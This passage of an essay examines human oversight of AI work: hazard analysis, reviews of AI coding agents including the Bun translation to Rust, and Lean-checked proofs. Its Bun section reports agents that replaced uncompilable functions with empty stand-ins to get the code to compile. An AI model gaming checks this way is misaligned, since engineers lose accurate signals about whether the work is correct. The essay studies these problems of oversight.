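Siddique acknowledges that the factors are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The closest evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, who did 19 percentage points worse with AI on work beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment shows that AI can harm skilled work, but not that the order of work makes the difference.

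Siddique states that an engineer reviewing an AI's draft does as well as one working unaided once the AI finds 74 percent of hazards, but the paper's own formula gives about 84 percent. At 74 percent, the final list would contain only 76 hazards out of 100. The correct figure strengthens Siddique's warning, because the AI would have to be nearly as good as the engineer before its draft stopped doing harm.

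The score of 0.88 for separate lists is for three engineers, while the 0.68 for reviewing a draft is for one. Reviewing a draft would score 0.73 with three engineers, and separate lists would score about 0.84 with one, just below the 0.85 for an engineer without AI. That drop makes little sense, because adding a second list cannot remove hazards from the first unless someone discards some while merging them. It occurs because the formula subtracts 12 percent for blind spots that everyone shares, even though the engineer's 0.85 already accounts for everything the engineer misses. Three engineers with a useless AI would also score 0.88, so almost all of the benefit comes from the extra people.

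The advantage of going first depends heavily on time. Siddique's text says that a shorter schedule would also weaken the engineer's first pass, but the formula for that arrangement leaves this out. Putting it back gives these scores:

| Share of the engineer's ability left by the schedule | Reviewing an AI draft | Engineer first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 85% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

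If managers cut the schedule equally in both cases, the engineer who goes first may do no better than the one who reviews a draft. Siddique's recommendation therefore works only if the organisation protects time for the first pass. Siddique argues for a minimum time allowance, but the headline comparison overstates how much the order of work matters.

The model also understates the benefit of drafts by leaving out the time they save, which an engineer could spend searching for more hazards. But its assumption that reviewers keep every correct entry and lose no time on false ones makes drafts look better, and is unrealistic if most of an AI's scenarios are invalid.

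I would still let the engineer look for hazards first where missing one could kill someone, because the AI can easily add its suggestions afterwards.

The German screening study gives some support to the idea that experts should form their own opinion before seeing AI output. Its safety-net alerts came after radiologists had formed theirs, but the study didn't compare them with earlier alerts. On the other hand, the experts working with Qi and colleagues reviewed ChatGPT's answers at every step and still ended up with more hazards than the published lists contained.

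### Better documents, less understanding

Even a complete list of hazards would not make a system safe. Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and people have to run the system afterwards. Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that people who make such decisions must understand the risks well enough to take responsibility for them.

A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system, because nobody could write one without that understanding. AI can now produce safety documents faster and make them more consistent and easier to read, while fewer people understand what they describe. Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on programming, where people can accumulate working software without the knowledge they need to correct it. They may not notice what they lack, because people often believe they understand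 something complicated until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

Operators who spend a week in a HAZOP meeting asking what happens when each valve sticks will probably know the plant much better when one does. If Bainbridge is right, a company that gets the same table of hazards from an AI saves that week, but its operators don't gain that knowledge.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turn the idea into a procedure. Decision-makers would have to show that they can reason about the safety argument, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. The tests might ask them to:

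- retell the formal argument as a story in their own words;
- defend it without help from an AI;
- predict how a change, such as weaker evidence or a new use for the system, would affect the argument before they see the answer;
- find two or three errors that someone has planted, or the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

Nobody can understand every part of a complex system, so decision-makers may rely on other people's knowledge, but they must explain why they trust it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

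In a 12-week trial, a team of four played the staff of an imaginary robot company that was considering an AI coding agent. Preparing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the safety case themselves. The team also replaced the original decision, whether to deploy the agent, with a less risky one about paying for more safeguards and evidence. But Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried the tests on anyone, so we don't know whether people who pass them make better decisions.

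Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be especially important. This seems right, because a reviewer can't easily predict the effect of a new change by repeating what the document says. Planted errors are a less convincing test. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors would still find all three planted errors in one test out of eight. An error on the page is also easier to find than a missing hazard. A better version would be to delete a few known hazards from the list and see whether the reviewer notices they are missing.

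### An experiment on working order

Researchers could settle much of this dispute with a randomised trial. They would ask experienced engineers to find hazards in the same unfamiliar system and randomly assign each one to work without AI, review a list drafted by AI, list hazards before the AI does, or make a list separately from the AI's for someone else to merge. The three AI groups would use the same model, and all four groups would have the same number of hours per engineer, including any merging.

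To score the lists, the researchers could pool every hazard that any group found and add some from unpublished incident reports, since a model may have read the published ones. Judges who did not know which group had found a hazard would decide whether it was real and how serious it was. The pooled list would still be incomplete, but the comparison would be fair as long as the list did not favour any group. The number of real hazards that reviewers found outside the AI's draft would also give the first direct estimate of f.

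A small trial might be enough. If engineers' scores typically differ by about 10 percentage points, about five engineers per group would usually be enough to detect the 22-point gap that Siddique predicts between reviewing a draft and going first. Detecting a five-point gap would take more than 60 per group. A month later, the researchers could take away the documents and ask the engineers to predict what would happen if part of the system changed.

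An experiment with fixed hours would not test whether managers shorten the schedule after seeing an AI finish a draft in minutes, which is one of Siddique's four effects. To test that, researchers would have to compare the hours companies allow for hazard studies before and after they adopt AI.

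## Software engineers supervising AI coding agents

AI agents now write much of software engineers' code, so these engineers review AI drafts far more often than safety engineers do. A coding agent is a language model that can read a program's files, change them and run commands. The engineer describes what the program should do, and the agent writes the code and tests it. The engineer then reads all of the code, reads a sample, or relies on other checks.

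Engineers normally change a shared program through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the program. Review catches mistakes and spreads knowledge of the code beyond the person who wrote it.

Engineers can make an agent wait for approval before each action, which is level five on the ten-level scale of automation. They can also let it act first and report afterwards, which is level seven.

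### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. It was originally written in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

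In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, had agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. (He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model that did the translation.)

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Typically one wrote a piece of code, two looked for faults in it, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw only the proposed changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

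Sumner made the main decisions himself. He chose Rust and decided to translate all the code at once, keeping the old structure so that his team would still recognise it. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tested the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

Sumner also watched for failures in the process. When he told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Instead of fixing these by hand, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

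The translation added about a million lines, or 90,000 a day, far more than one person could read. Sumner read a lot of it beside the original, but he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which are in TypeScript and so could run on both versions. They made more than a million checks, and Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped any. When every test passed, he merged the new code into the project but did not yet release it as a finished version.

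Few projects can be checked this well. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, and the agent that writes the feature often writes its tests too.

Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig checked an assumption and also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added. The translation would have looked faithful to a reviewer comparing the two texts. In another case, an agent failed to replace a temporary value, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

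The new version of Bun also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has used it in its own coding agent, Claude Code, since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that was not yet generally available.

### Twice as many changes, but less review

Most engineers use agents for new work rather than translation, and early results for new work were discouraging. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but thought it had made them 20 percent faster.

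That result now describes outdated tools. METR (2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less, though both results could be due to chance. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers admitted withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part at all. (METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.)

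*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 they had roughly doubled it.

| | Before the target | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
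| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes among coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI had increased output about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling happened to everyone at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. The exact size of AI's effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily.

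The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. If reviewers had been letting through many more serious faults, we would expect it to rise. But this measure misses faults that nobody notices or that developers patch instead of undoing, and it does not measure whether anyone still understands the program. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, more than new features did, and we cannot tell from the data whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

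The percentages also don't show how the amount of review changed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more of this work than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

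Open-source AI projects show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people had reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. It was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before they had agents, so AI does not fully explain the low rate.

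### More code, but few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked beyond pull requests to finished software. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use, and compared these developers with similar ones. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180 percent.

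The effect on finished software was much smaller. According to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases, though LeadDev puts the increase in releases at 20 percent. App stores received more new apps, but total use of apps did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck. Code is of little use until somebody has decided what to build, reviewed it and fitted it into the rest of the program. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one can barely make up for a shortage of the other. A simple model with that elasticity shows how strong the effect can be:

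output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of coding and H is the amount of human work such as review, and both equal 1 before AI. The exponent −3 is calculated from the elasticity of 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25), and the equal weights are an illustrative assumption. If coding rises by 180 percent and human work stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26 percent. If coding rose by 180 percent and human work by 20 percent, output would rise by 47 percent.

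This helps explain how pull requests can double at one company while releases rise by only about 30 percent elsewhere. A pull request is an intermediate step, and one release may contain hundreds of them. He and colleagues did not measure how much the extra changes accomplished. The company also kept its pull requests moving partly by having software do more of the reviewing, which eased the bottleneck but did not remove the need for judgement.

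Releases and downloads are imperfect measures too. A team that releases an update every week may double the improvements in each one without releasing more often. People also have limited time for apps, so better apps may replace old ones without raising total use. Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software, and that some of the new code may not have shipped yet.

### Learning enough to review

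Reviewing code requires much of the knowledge needed to write it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done through Anthropic, tested whether people still acquire that knowledge when AI helps them. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

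According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, programmers who used AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz, while those without it averaged 67 percent. The paper describes this as a 17 percent reduction, but the difference is 17 percentage points, a reduction of about a quarter. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

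Their scores varied with how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Handed over more and more of the work | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 minutes |
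| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 86% | 24 minutes |

Only 26 people used AI, so each row describes a few of them. They also chose their own approach, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

The difference in scores was especially large for debugging, which is the skill an engineer needs to catch an agent's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learnt more because they ran into errors and had to solve them. The programmers who used AI failed to learn a new skill, whereas the experienced Polish endoscopists may have lost an established one. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of coding experience, so this can happen to senior engineers as well as beginners.

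The Decoder points out that the experiment covered a single one-hour task with a chat assistant. Agents require even less involvement, so they might do more harm to learning. If an agent will always write the code that uses a library like Trio, an engineer may not need to know the library well, except when deciding whether the agent used it correctly.

Experience seems to help developers benefit from AI, though not everywhere. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers. The less experienced used AI most, but the productivity gains went to the more experienced. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers at different levels of seniority gained about equally.

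### Does less approval mean less supervision?

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that experienced users of Claude Code were more likely than new users to let it work without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often. This suggests that they had stopped checking routine steps and were watching for signs of trouble. If they had simply become complacent, we would expect them to interrupt less often.

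Interruptions could also rise for other reasons. An engineer who has to approve each action can refuse a bad one, but an engineer who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Turning approvals off could therefore increase interruptions even if the engineer noticed fewer problems. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

If an agent requests permission 200 times a day and nearly every request is harmless, the engineer will probably start approving requests without reading them, so requiring approval for every action does not guarantee careful supervision. Sumner did not approve individual edits, but his supervision was better directed than automatic approval would have been, because he noticed when agents were producing empty functions and changed the process.

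The evidence from He and colleagues is less reassuring. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests and no extra time has to read less of each one or skip some, although a reviewer may also approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

Companies could test how well engineers review AI-written code by planting known faults in a random sample of changes and counting how many faults the reviewers catch. They could also check whether engineers spend more time reviewing risky changes, such as those to payments or passwords, than harmless ones. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

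Reading a random sample mainly helps to estimate the quality of the code. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in a month and 20 contain a serious fault. An engineer who reads 50 at random has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one faulty change, but will on average find only one of the 20. The engineer then has to look for its cause and for similar faults, as Sumner did.

### Judgements that AI still makes badly

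Tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, suggest some limits to relying on AI reviewers when people cannot review everything. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff gave models tasks from their own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026 the best models averaged 65 percent.

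Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models tested in November met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging about 82 percent, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

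That last weakness matters most for review, because a model that overrates its own work may also approve code it would have written the same way. Using a separate copy of the model as the reviewer, as Sumner did, removes the influence of the writer's reasoning but not the blind spots the copies share. Rust's compiler and Bun's tests were valuable partly because they did not depend on Claude's assessment of the code.

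Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, whose staff judged the models by their own standards, so the results may not apply to ordinary programming. The best score also rose by about 17 percentage points in a month. But planning research and recognising what matters resemble the work Sumner kept for himself, which was deciding whether Bun should move to Rust and how to tell whether it had worked.

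### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have a much stronger check than code review. Proofs written in the programming language Lean are precise enough for a small program to verify every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote them.

In October 2026, Axiom Math used Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

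The work also exposed mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Most were minor, but Axiom singled out 34 as significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom's agents proved it another way.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A person could easily write this in Lean using its "natural numbers", which include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a properly written statement, though nobody could prove it.

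Axiom's final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups. As of November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. At 100 lines an hour, reading all the definitions would take 56 hours, while reading the whole proof would take more than 200 working years. Lean therefore makes an otherwise impossible review manageable, though an expert still has to check the definitions.

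The proof is good evidence that the definitions are right. If Axiom had defined one of the 26 groups incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and Lean would have rejected any proof of it. But the proof would not reveal a definition that is too broad. If the definition of one family accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true.

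When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

The three kinds of work leave different judgements to people:

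| | Ordinary pull request | Bun's translation | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software checks | Whatever somebody has written tests for | The old version's tests and many of Rust's memory rules | Every step |
| What a person has to judge | Whether the change is correct and worth having | Whether the tests cover what users need | Whether the statement and definitions are right |
| What can get through | A fault with no test | A difference with no test | A proof of the wrong statement |

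Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a program does exactly what its specification requires. Someone has to write that specification, and for most programs a complete one would be long and hard to check, and could be wrong. MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, moved the stabiliser as designed, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

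Even in mathematics, experts warn against putting speed first. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes AI's ability to prove theorems but raises concerns about calls to translate the whole subject into Lean as quickly as possible, because doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. For instance, a wrong definition in a shared library could affect every theorem that uses it, and Lean would still accept the proofs.
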